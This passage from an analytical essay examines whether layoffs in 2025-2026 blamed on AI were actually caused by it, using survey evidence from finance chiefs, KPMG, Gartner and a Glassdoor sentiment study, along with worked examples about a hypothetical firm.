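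Over-hiring is the best-supported explanation. The New York Times article, citing the tracking site Layoffs.fyi, reported that technology companies had cut more than 700,000 employees worldwide since 2022, and attributed much of this to a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. The timing fits, because the layoffs began before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. But the explanation gets weaker over time, because a company that hired too many people in 2021 and has already had several rounds of layoffs should have fewer surplus employees left to dismiss in 2026.

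Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, also pointed to interest rates. When the Federal Reserve raised them, borrowing became more expensive and the job market slowed. Higher rates explain weak hiring across the economy better than they explain layoffs at a company like Amazon, which had about $90 billion in cash. Challenger's table of reasons has no row for interest rates, so any job cuts they caused are probably counted under market conditions or restructuring.

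Gimbel suspected that some companies were also hiding trouble with tariffs and falling immigration. Gimbel told Rogelberg that no chief executive is going to tell investors, "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO." Employers blamed tariffs for 7,908 job cuts in 2025, about a seventh of the number they blamed on AI. If Gimbel is right, the tariff figure is too low. But tariffs mainly hurt companies that buy or sell physical goods, and many of the well-known cuts blamed on AI were at software companies such as Salesforce and Atlassian, where tariffs are not an obvious reason to dismiss support staff.

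Dow, a chemicals manufacturer, would be a better test of the idea than Atlassian because it is exposed to trade costs and industrial demand in a way that Atlassian isn't. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that chemical companies announced 4,701 job cuts in January 2026, mostly in one announcement from Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation. The firm's total for AI that month was 7,624, so if that included Dow's cuts, Dow could account for more than half of it. Anyone checking Dow's explanation would want to know which plants and offices lost people and what automation was running there.

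The wider economy was weak. AEI's *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026) cites a Moody's Analytics estimate that monthly job growth had fallen from about 175,000 to near zero. Moody's attributed the fall to immigration restrictions, which reduced the supply of workers, and to tariffs, government budget cuts and uncertainty, which reduced demand. Not all of these causes lead to layoffs. A shortage of workers, for example, normally gives companies a reason to keep the ones they have.

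Amazon and ASML blamed their layoffs on having too many management layers, while their sales were rising. Employers gave restructuring as the reason for 133,611 American job cuts in 2025, more than twice the number they attributed to AI. This slightly weakens the AI-washing theory. If investors accept "we have too many managers" as a reason for layoffs, an employer without a better explanation doesn't need to invent a story about AI.

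Unlike the other explanations, the wish to please investors mostly concerns how a company describes its layoffs. It can explain why a company that cut 1,000 jobs because it had over-hired then mentioned AI. Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the New York Times that an anticipatory layoff lets executives signal, "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings." She called this much more "investor-friendly" than admitting that the business is ailing.

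Investors don't seem to have been very impressed. The Irish Times reported in August 2026 that fewer than half of the job-cut announcements in the past year had lifted the company's share price the next day. Shares in companies that named AI as a factor did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, over the 30 trading days after the announcement.

That weakens Andy Challenger's February claim that markets reward mentions of AI. Executives may still have blamed AI in the hope of a reward they didn't get. The poor share performance could even support the accusation, since shares would be expected to lag if companies in trouble were more likely than healthy ones to blame AI. But the sell-off in software companies could also explain the lag, because many of the employers naming AI were in that industry.

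### Late gains and early cuts

Defenders of the employers can reply that new technology often takes years to show results. The usual precedent is computing. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Rogelberg recounts that American productivity growth had slowed from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, despite microprocessors and memory chips. Growth then rose by about 1.5 percentage points between 1995 and 2005.

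Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, suggested that AI might follow a "J-curve", in which results first get worse and then improve sharply. A company at the bottom of the curve has paid for the software and for reorganising its records, but its employees are still learning to use the system, so it doesn't have the benefits yet. The 13% of companies in PwC's survey that AI had only made worse off could be in this position, although they could also have bought software that doesn't work.

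The J-curve explains why weak returns in 2025 needn't mean weak returns in 2028, but it is a poor defence of the claim that AI has already replaced workers. If the gains haven't arrived, AI isn't doing the work yet, and a company at the bottom of the curve may need extra people while it runs the old and new systems together. The defence works only for employers who say they are cutting jobs early, and even for them the precedent is discouraging. The productivity boom began eight years after Solow's remark, so an employer that dismissed its clerks in 1987 because it expected computers to do their work soon could have waited years for that to happen.

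In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that American productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025 and that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". As evidence, he pointed out that output was growing at an annual rate of about 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while official revisions had cut the year's job gains to just 181,000. This need not contradict Oxford Economics, which had found no general acceleration in productivity a month earlier, because Oxford Economics was writing about several advanced economies and Brynjolfsson only about the United States.

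If AI were replacing workers, output would grow with few extra workers. Other things could produce the same pattern, including a boom in building data centres, which adds a lot to output but relatively few permanent jobs. The American executives surveyed in November 2025 put AI's total effect on productivity over three years at 0.24%. Even if all of that had come in 2025, it would explain less than a tenth of the 2.7% growth. The executives may have missed most of AI's effect, but it seems more likely that most of the growth had other causes.

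The other reply is that companies may cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. The main evidence that this was widespread is a survey by Davenport and Srinivasan, published in the Harvard Business Review in January 2026. In it, 60% of executives said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI.

That 60% is hard to reconcile with the executive survey, in which about 90% of respondents reported no effect on employment. Part of the gap may come from the wording. Yotzov and colleagues asked how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected the number of employees. An executive who cut jobs in anticipation of AI, before it was in use, could truthfully answer "no impact". The wording probably can't explain the whole gap, so the two surveys must also have reached rather different companies. But if the wording explains even some of the gap, the 90% result leaves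 out some anticipatory cuts, and commentators can't use it to show that those cuts had nothing to do with AI.

The forecasts behind such cuts may have been wrong. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) found that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Companies therefore often seem to have sincerely expected AI to shrink their staff, but to have been wrong more than half the time. Respondents were no more cautious in 2026, when 39% expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year.

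## March 2026: finance chiefs and US chief executives report

In March 2026, economists from Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks published a survey of American finance chiefs. Its findings weaken the argument that poor returns on AI are a reason to doubt that layoffs are due to AI. On average, the finance chiefs thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but had raised revenue by much less and cut almost no jobs. They expected job losses in 2026, mostly at large companies.

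Baslandze and colleagues questioned members of The CFO Survey, a panel that Duke runs with the Richmond and Atlanta Feds. According to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), 603 panel members answered in November and December 2025. Another 145 finance executives, including Duke alumni in finance and technology, answered by mid-January. The revised paper of 27 May uses 734 answers, and its main results are almost identical to the earlier version's.

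The response rate was about 24% for the whole panel and 45% for members who had answered any of its surveys in the previous two years. The median company had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, so it was somewhat larger than Harbour Claims. About 22% of the companies, or roughly 160, had at least 500 employees, which the researchers call "large".

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) give the exact questions in *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”*. One was "how has your firm's use of AI affected the following outcomes" over the last 12 months, with a list that included output per worker, total employment and revenue. Respondents chose from seven answers, from a rise of more than 10% to a fall of more than 10%, with "little to no change" in the middle. The researchers scored a rise of 1–5% as 3%, a rise of 5–10% as about 7.5% and anything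 higher as 15%. A second question covered the next 12 months.

### Effects on large and small companies

These averages count every company equally:

| Effect of AI | Small, 2025 | Small, 2026 (expected) | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +1.67% | +2.97% | +2.10% | +3.06% |
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.82% | +1.04% | +1.83% |
| Total employment | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.01% | −0.70% |
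| Operating costs, excluding labour | +0.16% | +0.09% | +0.03% | −0.32% |
| Buildings, equipment and intangible assets | +0.32% | +0.70% | +0.60% | +1.13% |

The 2025 figures match PwC's in one respect, showing that AI had hardly changed costs. They also show no net job losses from AI, but the 54,836 cuts employers attributed to it that year are only about 0.04% of the workforce the researchers cover, far too few for a survey of this size to detect.

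Large companies expected to lose jobs to AI in 2026, and small ones expected to add a few. Baslandze and colleagues found that, among companies that had invested in AI, those that rated lower labour costs as a very or extremely important motive expected employment to fall by about one percentage point more in 2026 than the others did. The difference for 2025 was small enough to be due to chance. It seems that companies hoping to save on wages mostly hadn't done so yet, as one would expect if they were going to make anticipatory cuts.

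The survey gives less support to the idea that ordinary companies need to cut jobs to fund AI. The median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, which it could cover by dismissing four people at Harbour's cost of $80,000 per employee. Most of the money was for subscriptions, services and training. Growth in capital per worker explained only about 15% of the productivity gains the researchers calculated. Cutting thousands of jobs to pay for AI makes more sense at the few companies that build data centres or develop their own AI products, but the researchers deliberately focused on other companies.

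### Perceived and implied productivity

The finance chiefs' answers give two measures of productivity. The first, which the researchers call "reported" or perceived productivity, is the direct answer about output per worker. The second comes from subtracting AI's effect on employment from its effect on revenue:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

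If AI raises a company's revenue by 3% and leaves its staff unchanged, its implied gain is 3%. If revenue stays the same and AI reduces staff by 3%, the implied gain is also 3%. The results for all companies were:

| Average gain due to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Finance companies had an implied gain of about 0.8% in 2025, while manufacturers, builders and low-skill services such as shops and hotels had about 0.4%. For 2026, companies in finance and high-skill services expected more than 2%. The perceived gain was larger than the implied one in every sector. The median implied gain was zero in both years, so many companies had no gain despite the positive averages.

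At Harbour Claims, the two measures could differ even if everyone answered honestly. While its handlers use the hours they save to clear a backlog, Harbour's finance chief could fairly say that output per worker had risen by 1–5% and that revenue and employment had hardly changed. The perceived gain would be 3% and the implied gain zero. The implied measure would show the improvement only once Harbour sold more or employed fewer people.

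Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay in revenue, along with improvements in quality that customers haven't yet paid for. In the Richmond Fed's *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), John Graham, the Duke professor who directs the survey, gives the example of a company that trains its staff in the first half of 2026, produces more in the second half and sells the extra output in 2027. The researchers see a sign of the delay in all four sectors, where the perceived gain for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain for 2026. This is weak evidence, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people, and finance chiefs who are too optimistic about AI today may well be too optimistic about next year's sales.

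The gap has other possible explanations. Competition may force a company to pass its savings on to customers, in which case each worker produces more but revenue stays flat. Employees may save time on one task and lose it on another, such as checking the AI's work. Or the finance chiefs may be wrong about output, which many companies outside manufacturing don't measure. The gap remains when the researchers score every answer at the bottom or the top of its range, so the scoring doesn't explain it.

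*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also gives reason for caution. It found that big American companies with deeper AI adoption didn't consistently have higher revenue per employee. This is a crude test, since revenue per employee depends heavily on the type of business, and companies with less productive staff may be keener to adopt AI. Still, it uses actual revenue instead of executives' impressions.

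If the perceived gains are even partly real, they weaken the argument that companies without returns from AI can't have replaced anyone with it. A company whose staff can produce 1.8% more but which sells only 0.6% more could cut about 1% of its jobs without losing sales, and AI would have replaced those workers. But an average gain of 2% or 3% is far too small to support the boldest claims, such as that of Block, which dismissed about 40% of its staff.

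### How the researchers reached 502,000 jobs

For a national estimate, the researchers weighted the companies to match the mix of sectors and sizes in the US Census, and gave more weight to those with more employees. They then applied each sector's average to its total employment:

| Sector | Expected change in 2026 | Jobs in the sector (approximate) | Expected net job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and construction | −0.26% | 22 million | 58,000 |
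| Low-skill services | −0.12% | 51 million | 62,000 |
| High-skill services | −0.51% | 53 million | 271,000 |
| Finance | −1.20% | 9 million | 111,000 |
| Total | −0.37% | 136 million | 502,000 |

(The sector sizes follow from dividing the job losses by the percentages.)

Without the weights, the expected fall is only about 0.1%. The 502,000 figure therefore depends mostly on the roughly 160 large companies, or about 40 per sector if evenly spread. In manufacturing and construction and in low-skill services, the margin of error includes zero.

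In March the researchers gave a 95% range of 78,000 to 925,000 for the total, and in May they narrowed it to 262,000 to 741,000 without having collected better data. Adding up the margins of error for the four sectors, as if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, gives the wider range. Treating the errors as independent, so that some cancel out, gives the narrower one. The second method is more common, but it would understate the uncertainty if, for example, finance chiefs in every sector had overestimated how fast AI would improve. The May paper gives the total as 501,836, which is far more precise than the uncertainty justifies.

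### The ninefold claim

On 24 March, *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) compared the 502,000 with the roughly 55,000 job cuts that employers had attributed to AI in the Challenger count for 2025, a ratio of about nine. Fortune calculated this ratio, and the paper by Baslandze and colleagues contains no such comparison.

The two numbers are not directly comparable because Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up announced cuts, while the finance chiefs estimated the net change in total employment. Total employment also falls when a company leaves vacancies unfilled. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both years, but the finance chiefs reported essentially no net effect in 2025, so 502,000 cannot be expressed as a multiple of the 2025 figure.

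As a rough adjustment, if a third of the 502,000 reduction came from existing employees leaving, as British executives expected, that would be about 170,000 people, or three times the Challenger figure, and some of them would leave by choice. But 502,000 is a net figure, so shrinking companies must have expected to lose more jobs than that in total. The survey is consistent with a large increase in AI layoffs in 2026, but it doesn't show how many times higher they would be.

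The survey also asked finance chiefs to describe the roles and responsibilities of employees who "were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools", with no time limit. Half answered that AI would replace none, 6% were unsure and 44% described some replacement. Angelo wrote that this 44% planned some AI-related job cuts, but the question did not ask about planned cuts, and a company that had handed its data entry to AI in 2024 and moved the clerks to other work could be among them. On average, companies in the 44% expected AI to reduce employment by 0.55% in 2026.

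The article was less alarming than its headline. It called the expected loss a "rounding error" against the whole workforce and quoted Graham as saying, "It's not the doomsday job scenario". *AI, productivity, and work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, describes the near-term outlook as "reallocation, not mass layoffs". It forecasts that routine clerical work will shrink by about two percentage points as a share of jobs by 2028, and that skilled technical work will make up part of the difference.

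### Why the executive survey showed smaller gains

The two surveys took place at almost the same time and the Atlanta Fed helped run both, but their results on productivity are far apart:

| | CFO survey | Executive survey, US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Past effect on productivity | +1.8% in one year (implied: +0.6%) | +0.24% over three years |
| Past effect on employment | About zero in one year | −0.09% over three years |
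| Expected effect on productivity | +3.0% in one year (implied: +1.8%) | +2.25% over three years |
| Expected effect on employment | −0.37% in one year | −1.19% over three years |

Baslandze and colleagues write that the executive survey's findings "generally corroborate ours". The findings on jobs do, since a fall of 0.37% a year for three years comes to 1.1%, very close to the 1.19% that American executives expected. The productivity results agree less closely than the quotation suggests.

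The results probably differ mainly because of the surveys' wording. The CFO survey asked about "output per worker", which respondents could take to include faster drafting or a smaller backlog. The executive survey asked about "the volume of sales per employee", which is much closer to implied productivity. In the CFO survey, at least a quarter of companies perceived a gain in 2025, but no more than a quarter had an implied gain. In the executive survey, only 9% of American respondents reported any effect on productivity. Defining productivity by sales therefore removes much of the disagreement, though the CFO survey's implied gain of 0.6% in one year is still well above the executive survey's 0.24% over three years.

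The scoring may explain some of the remaining difference. The CFO survey's highest answer counted as 15%, while the executive survey's counted as 7.5%, so a few enthusiastic companies could raise the CFO average much more. The finance chiefs had also just answered questions about why they had invested in AI. Those questions listed better productivity as a possible reason, which may have encouraged them to see productivity gains.

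The sample could also matter, because Duke alumni in finance and technology probably work at companies that use AI more than most. But an unusual mix of sectors and sizes can't be the main reason, since weighting the companies to resemble the national economy lowers the perceived gain for 2025 only from 1.8% to 1.7%. The different time spans make the discrepancy harder to explain, because three years of AI should have had at least as much effect as the last year alone.

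For judging layoffs, the sales-based results are the safer ones to use, since respondents have figures for sales and headcount.

### KPMG's chief executives

The companies in KPMG's survey were closer in size to those whose layoffs made the news. KPMG (2026), which like PwC sells advice on AI, surveyed 100 US chief executives of companies with revenue above $500 million. More than a third of the companies had revenue above $10 billion. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), the survey ran from 26 January to 17 February, as Amazon, Pinterest and others were announcing cuts.

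The chief executives were split on what they expected as a direct result of AI over the next year: 55% expected to increase hiring, 36% expected no net change in their workforce, and 9%, or nine people, planned reductions. Even if KPMG had picked its respondents at random, the true share planning reductions could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

This result and the CFO survey, in which large companies expected AI to reduce employment, can both be right, because KPMG counted companies and the CFO survey estimated the size of the change. If nine of 100 equally large companies cut their staff by 10%, 55 grow by 1% and 36 stay the same, total employment falls by 0.35%, even though about six times as many companies grow as shrink. A company can also "increase hiring" without employing more people, for example by recruiting AI engineers while a larger number of clerks leave.

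More than one in five of the chief executives KPMG surveyed expected reductions in particular areas of the business, and most of those who did had reasons other than AI. If some of their companies later told investors that AI was the reason, it would be good evidence of AI-washing, but KPMG doesn't name the companies, so nobody outside the firm can check.

Tim Walsh, who heads KPMG in the United States, told Axios that most companies weren't realising a return, "nor can they see the return on investment of the AI they're deploying". Yet 57% of the chief executives in KPMG's survey said the returns and value from generative AI so far were in line with expectations. They may have expected little at this stage, or Walsh may have been talking about companies in general. In the past year, 64% had also changed how they measured returns to capture AI's value better, which would make expectations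 easier to meet.

Whichever is right, most of these chief executives planned to hire because of AI at a time when Walsh saw little return from it, so employers don't wait for returns before changing their staffing plans.

Answers to such questions also vary a lot with the wording. Axios reported that in a KPMG survey from the summer of 2025, 35% of chief executives worldwide planned reductions in some areas over two to five years because of AI. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* found that nearly a third of companies were already using AI to reduce headcount, although 53% planned to expand their workforce in 2026. A company that didn't replace one departing clerk could count towards that third, but its chief executive might not consider that a workforce reduction.

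Like the executives in the February survey, the finance chiefs gave their forecasts to researchers rather than investors, which makes it more likely that some of the anticipatory cuts of 2026 followed forecasts that executives believed. That doesn't show the forecasts were right. Baslandze and colleagues found that the panel's past predictions of sales, prices and wages were fairly accurate on average, but those predictions didn't cover AI's effect on headcount. Of the chief executives KPMG surveyed, 67% had an initial view of how AI would change roles but hadn't yet redefined any. To find out whether AI could do the work, researchers needed to look at companies after they had cut staff, as the research firm Gartner did later in the year.

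## May to August 2026: studies of companies that cut staff

On 5 May Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, reported that large companies with good returns from automation had cut staff about as often as those with poor returns. Neither PwC nor the economists behind the executive survey had published such a comparison, so their readers couldn't tell whether the companies cutting jobs were the ones where AI worked. Gartner's result suggests that large companies' decisions to cut jobs had little to do with how well the technology had performed, but it doesn't show why they made the cuts.

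### Gartner's 350 executives

Gartner surveyed 350 business executives worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies had at least $1 billion in annual revenue and were piloting or had deployed AI agents, "intelligent automation" or other autonomous technologies. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Reductions were nearly as common among companies with higher returns on investment from the technology as among those with modest gains or negative outcomes.

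Gartner published its survey in May but was finishing it just as PwC began its own, before Amazon, Block or Atlassian had announced the cuts that people were arguing about in 2026, so it can't show how those cuts turned out. The survey also covers more than AI, because Gartner's idea of "autonomous business" includes robotic process automation, a technology much older than ChatGPT in which software repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes.

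Gartner's press release doesn't include the wording of the questions, a definition of ROI or the number of jobs the companies cut, and the full report is reserved for clients. Gartner writes only that the companies "report workforce reductions", which could include closing a factory for lack of orders. At Harbour Claims' revenue of $200,000 per employee, a company with $1 billion in revenue would employ 5,000 people, and most employers of that size probably cut some jobs over a year or two. Because Gartner surveyed only companies that were using the technology, nobody can tell from its results whether 80% is unusual.

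Gartner (2026) found a much lower share in a separate survey that did ask about AI as the reason. Of 321 customer service and support leaders, 31% had laid off front-line staff in response to AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. That figure covers only one department and includes planned layoffs. But customer service is among the departments where AI replacement is most plausible, so many of the reductions counted in the 80% probably had other causes. Far more of these leaders, 85%, were giving their human agents additional responsibilities.

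Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study of 350 executives, thought the cuts were small. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, quotes her as calling them "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". She gave no figure, but small cuts would be consistent with the CFO survey, in which AI had almost no net effect on employment in 2025. But if Poitevin is right, the study is a poor guide to Block, which dismissed about 40% of its staff.

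### Why equal rates don't rule out AI

It's tempting to conclude that if companies cut jobs whether or not the technology paid off, the technology can't have been the reason. But companies with good and bad returns may have cut equally often for different reasons. This invented group of 100 companies would match Gartner's result:

| | Higher returns | Modest or negative returns |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40 | 60 |
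| Cut jobs because AI had taken over work | 20 | 0 |
| Cut jobs to pay for AI or in anticipation of it | 4 | 30 |
| Cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI | 8 | 18 |
| Total that cut jobs | 32 (80%) | 48 (80%) |

Here AI was the reason for 54 of the 80 decisions to cut jobs. If all 80 companies had cut them because of falling sales instead, the two percentages would be the same.

Equal rates are still some evidence against replacement by AI as a common cause of the job cuts. If AI had often taken over people's work, the companies where it performed best should have cut jobs more often than the others. The rates could still be equal, as the table shows, but only if the companies with poor returns had, by coincidence, cut jobs for other reasons at just the rate needed to make up the difference.

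Gartner compared the share of companies that cut jobs, not the size of the cuts, so its finding isn't strong evidence. A company that dismissed 20 people and one that dismissed 2,000 both count toward the 80%. Companies with high returns could have cut ten times as many jobs as the rest without affecting the comparison.

The sample is also small for comparing the two groups, since about 280 of the companies had cut staff and only 70 hadn't. If 40% of all the companies had higher returns, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 13 percentage points. A survey of this size might easily miss a ten-point difference in either direction.

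When Harbour cuts four jobs and keeps its clients, its return from AI rises from nothing to $320,000 a year. If executives counted saved wages as part of ROI, companies that had cut staff should have reported better returns, which makes the result more puzzling. These companies may have saved little compared with what they had spent on the technology, used up the first year's savings on severance pay, or left wages out of the calculation. Their remaining staff may also have got less done.

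Poitevin concluded that workforce reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return". Gartner's comparison can't establish this, because the companies that cut jobs may have been doing worse beforehand. A struggling company might break even on its AI system only because it cut jobs, while a healthy one breaks even without cuts. Their returns would be equal, even though the cuts helped the first company.

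According to Poitevin, the organisations that improve their ROI do it by "amplifying" people, which means investing more in skills, roles and ways of working that let employees guide the technology. That may be good advice, but in this survey it wasn't an alternative to cutting jobs. If reductions were about equally common in every group, roughly four in five of the companies with higher ROI had also cut staff. Angelo reported Poitevin as saying that the companies with high ROI were not the ones that reported AI-related reductions, which can't be right if the rates were nearly equal.

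According to The Irish Times, a 2026 paper also found that the companies that used AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it. As with PwC's "vanguard", it's hard to know whether the AI use or the growth came first, since a company that is already growing has more money for both software and staff.

Gartner's survey does not include the reason each company gave in public for its cuts, which limits what it can show about AI-washing. It does show that knowing only that a company was getting nothing from AI would not help an outsider guess whether it had cut staff.

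### Ma's research on layoffs and morale

In August, Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argued that layoffs attributed to AI make the remaining employees hostile to it, which prevents the productivity gains companies hoped for. If he is right, the February argument has cause and effect partly backwards. An employer could sincerely expect AI to take over some work, dismiss people too early, and then see no gain because the dismissals had turned the remaining staff against AI.

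Ma and his colleagues studied American public companies over the previous five years. They used millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor, a site where workers rate their employers anonymously, along with thousands of financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. Ma doesn't name the paper in his article, but it is probably *Tracking Artificial Intelligence Sentiment in the US Labor Market* by Ding, Ma, Wu and Yang, dated 26 April 2026. The same team runs an "AI Sentiment Tracker" that covers more than 3,200 firms, according to a June interview with Ma in the Miami Herald, *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

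To measure managers' optimism, the researchers analysed the tone of what managers said about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, the conference calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. For employees, they analysed the tone of comments about AI in the Glassdoor reviews. They calculated productivity from the companies' financial information, though Ma doesn't give the formula. These are the relationships he reports:

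| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| AI investment announcements and AI-attributed job cuts | They rose together |
| Employees' tone about AI after an AI-attributed layoff | Sharp decline |
| Employees' tone about AI and company productivity | Strong association: the worse the tone, the lower the productivity |
| Managers' tone about AI and company productivity | No significant relationship |
| AI-attributed layoffs and company productivity | No direct estimate |

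The missing estimate matters because The Conversation, the site that first published the article, ran it under the headline *Layoffs tied to AI hurt worker productivity*. Ma reports that layoffs worsen employees' tone and that companies where the tone is worse are less productive, but he doesn't give the size of either effect. He links layoffs to productivity by combining these two findings, and doesn't report comparing productivity before and after layoffs.

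Combining the two findings works only if a worse tone lowers productivity. Suppose a layoff lowers employees' tone by ten points on a 100-point scale, and companies with a tone ten points lower are 2% less productive. The layoff would then lower productivity by 2%. But if half of that 2% gap exists because employees dislike tools that don't work, the loss is 1%, and if the whole gap exists for that reason, there is no loss.

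Ma's findings suggest that low productivity explains some of the negative sentiment. Employees' harshest comments were about job security, but they also complained about poor training and doubted whether AI improved productivity at all. An employee who writes that the new software wastes time is describing low productivity rather than causing it. In the June interview, Ma said that the results "basically" meant that employees' negative sentiment was hurting productivity, but an association alone can't show that.

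### What managers' optimism can tell you

Managers were consistently optimistic about AI, but their optimism was not significantly related to their companies' productivity. Ma took this to mean that employees' feelings matter more for getting results from AI. A simpler explanation is that managers were mostly talking about the future, and their forecasts need not match their companies' past results. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that about 95% of the sentences on earnings calls that discussed both AI and productivity referred to future gains.

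A statistical problem supports the same conclusion. If nearly every manager sounds cheerful, the differences between them are small and may reflect little more than personal style. Similarly, if every restaurant owner rated their own food nine or ten out of ten, the ratings would show almost no relationship to its quality, even if the owners knew exactly how good it was.

The finding suggests that AI is no more likely to be working at companies whose chief executives sound excited about it. That gives outsiders a reason to ignore the tone of an earnings call when they judge a layoff.

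### Is it AI, or is it layoffs?

Ma's most believable result is that employees' tone worsened after layoffs attributed to AI, and it has some independent support. Cai's *Mixed Signals* summarises research at Columbia Business School on companies affected by generative AI. These companies hired less and looked for AI skills, while their employees worried about job security and viewed their chief executives and the business outlook less favourably.

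But people dislike layoffs whatever the reason. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow* matched reviews from 2021 to 2025 with layoff records and found that worker satisfaction stayed lower for more than two years after a layoff. Someone who has just lost half their team is unlikely to praise the company's chatbot, even if the company never mentioned AI in the announcement. To separate reactions to AI from reactions to layoffs, researchers would have to compare layoffs attributed to AI with equally large layoffs that employers blamed on something else. Ma's article doesn't make that comparison.

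Few of the millions of reviews discuss AI, so they are a more limited source than their number suggests. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes a similar analysis, by an organisation called AIDE, of reviews of S&P 500 companies. AIDE found 4,278 reviews that discussed AI from January 2024 to June 2026, or about nine per company. If as few of Ma's reviews discuss AI, many companies would have only one or two such reviews on either side of a layoff announcement, and he would have to pool many companies to see any pattern.

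Glassdoor reviewers are also self-selected. People who have just been through a layoff have more reason than usual to write a review, whether they kept or lost their jobs. Former employees can post too, and their anger would lower the average tone, but it can't make the company less productive because they no longer work there.

Ma identifies AI layoffs from company announcements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) warns against measuring AI's effects this way, since companies have incentives both to exaggerate and to hide AI's role. This flaw is much less serious in a study of morale than in a study of how many people AI has replaced, because employees react to what they hear. An employer that blames AI for a layoff caused by poor sales may still make its workers afraid of AI, so AI-washing could hurt the company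 even if nobody exposed it.

### Arithmetic and troubled companies

Fewer employees normally means higher sales per employee, so the simplest kind of arithmetic works against Ma's conclusion. If layoffs really do go with lower productivity, they do so in spite of it. Two other things could still produce a misleading decline: the timing of the figures and the sort of company that cuts jobs. Harbour Claims, which starts with sales of $200,000 per employee, can illustrate both:

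| What happens at Harbour | Sales | Employees in the figures | Sales per employee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people leave, all clients stay | $20.0m | 96 | about $208,000 | +4% |
| Some clients leave, then four people | $19.2m | 96 | $200,000 | None |
| The same, but the four are still on the payroll at year-end | $19.2m | 100 | $192,000 | −4% |
| More clients leave, then four people | $18.0m | 96 | $187,500 | −6% |

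In the last three rows, Harbour cuts jobs because it has lost business. A researcher who looked only at layoffs and sales per employee might conclude from the bottom two rows that the layoffs had damaged productivity. The payroll problem affects public companies because they usually publish their headcount only once a year.

Ma may have used a broader measure that also accounts for equipment and software. In that case, heavy spending on AI would lower measured productivity until sales rose to match. He found that announcements of AI investment and of AI-attributed job cuts rise together, so the companies that cut jobs may often be those that had just spent heavily on AI.

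Some evidence suggests that troubled companies are over-represented among those cutting staff. Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*, an aggregator's summary of the bank's research, reports that companies announcing cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industries, and faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending. A company under such pressure might get poor results from AI and have unhappy employees whether or not it laid anyone off.

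So selection could explain much of the link between employees' tone and productivity. It's less likely to explain why tone drops sharply when a company announces a layoff, unless bad news about the business usually comes out at the same time.

Even if Ma is right about the companies he studied, AI-attributed layoffs can't explain weak returns in general. About nine in ten respondents to the executive survey reported that AI had not changed their headcount, so such layoffs can't have erased the gains at most of those companies. Workers could still become afraid because of layoffs at other employers, and Ma cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI. But that fear would be a problem for every company, including those that had promised to keep all their staff.

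Ma found that some companies laid people off before they invested in AI, to free up capital for it. This supports the view that some job cuts fund AI, although Ma doesn't say how many. In the interview with the Miami Herald, he said that AI was still more expensive than people in many professions, but that its cost would fall and he expected massive layoffs within five to ten years.

### What investors made of the announcements

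Employers may blame AI for job cuts to please investors, but two analyses of share prices suggest that this often doesn't work. In a Financial Times analysis that The Irish Times carried in August, fewer than half of the announcements lifted the share price the next day, and companies naming AI trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10% over about six weeks. Ma's team found much the same over five years. The average reaction was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero.

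The next-day result is best read as no clear reaction in either direction. Share prices rise on only slightly more than half of all days, so rises after fewer than half of the announcements don't clearly show disapproval. The article doesn't state how many announcements the newspaper examined, but if there were 50 and each had an even chance of a rise, anything from about 18 to 32 rises would be unremarkable.

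Almost 10% in six weeks is a large gap, and harder to attribute to chance. But the Nasdaq is a poor benchmark for some of the companies that named AI, such as Lufthansa, a German airline, and Standard Chartered, a British bank, whose shares wouldn't be expected to track American technology shares. The software companies' shares were already falling, so it would be more informative to compare them with other software companies. If those fell just as much, the layoffs made no difference.

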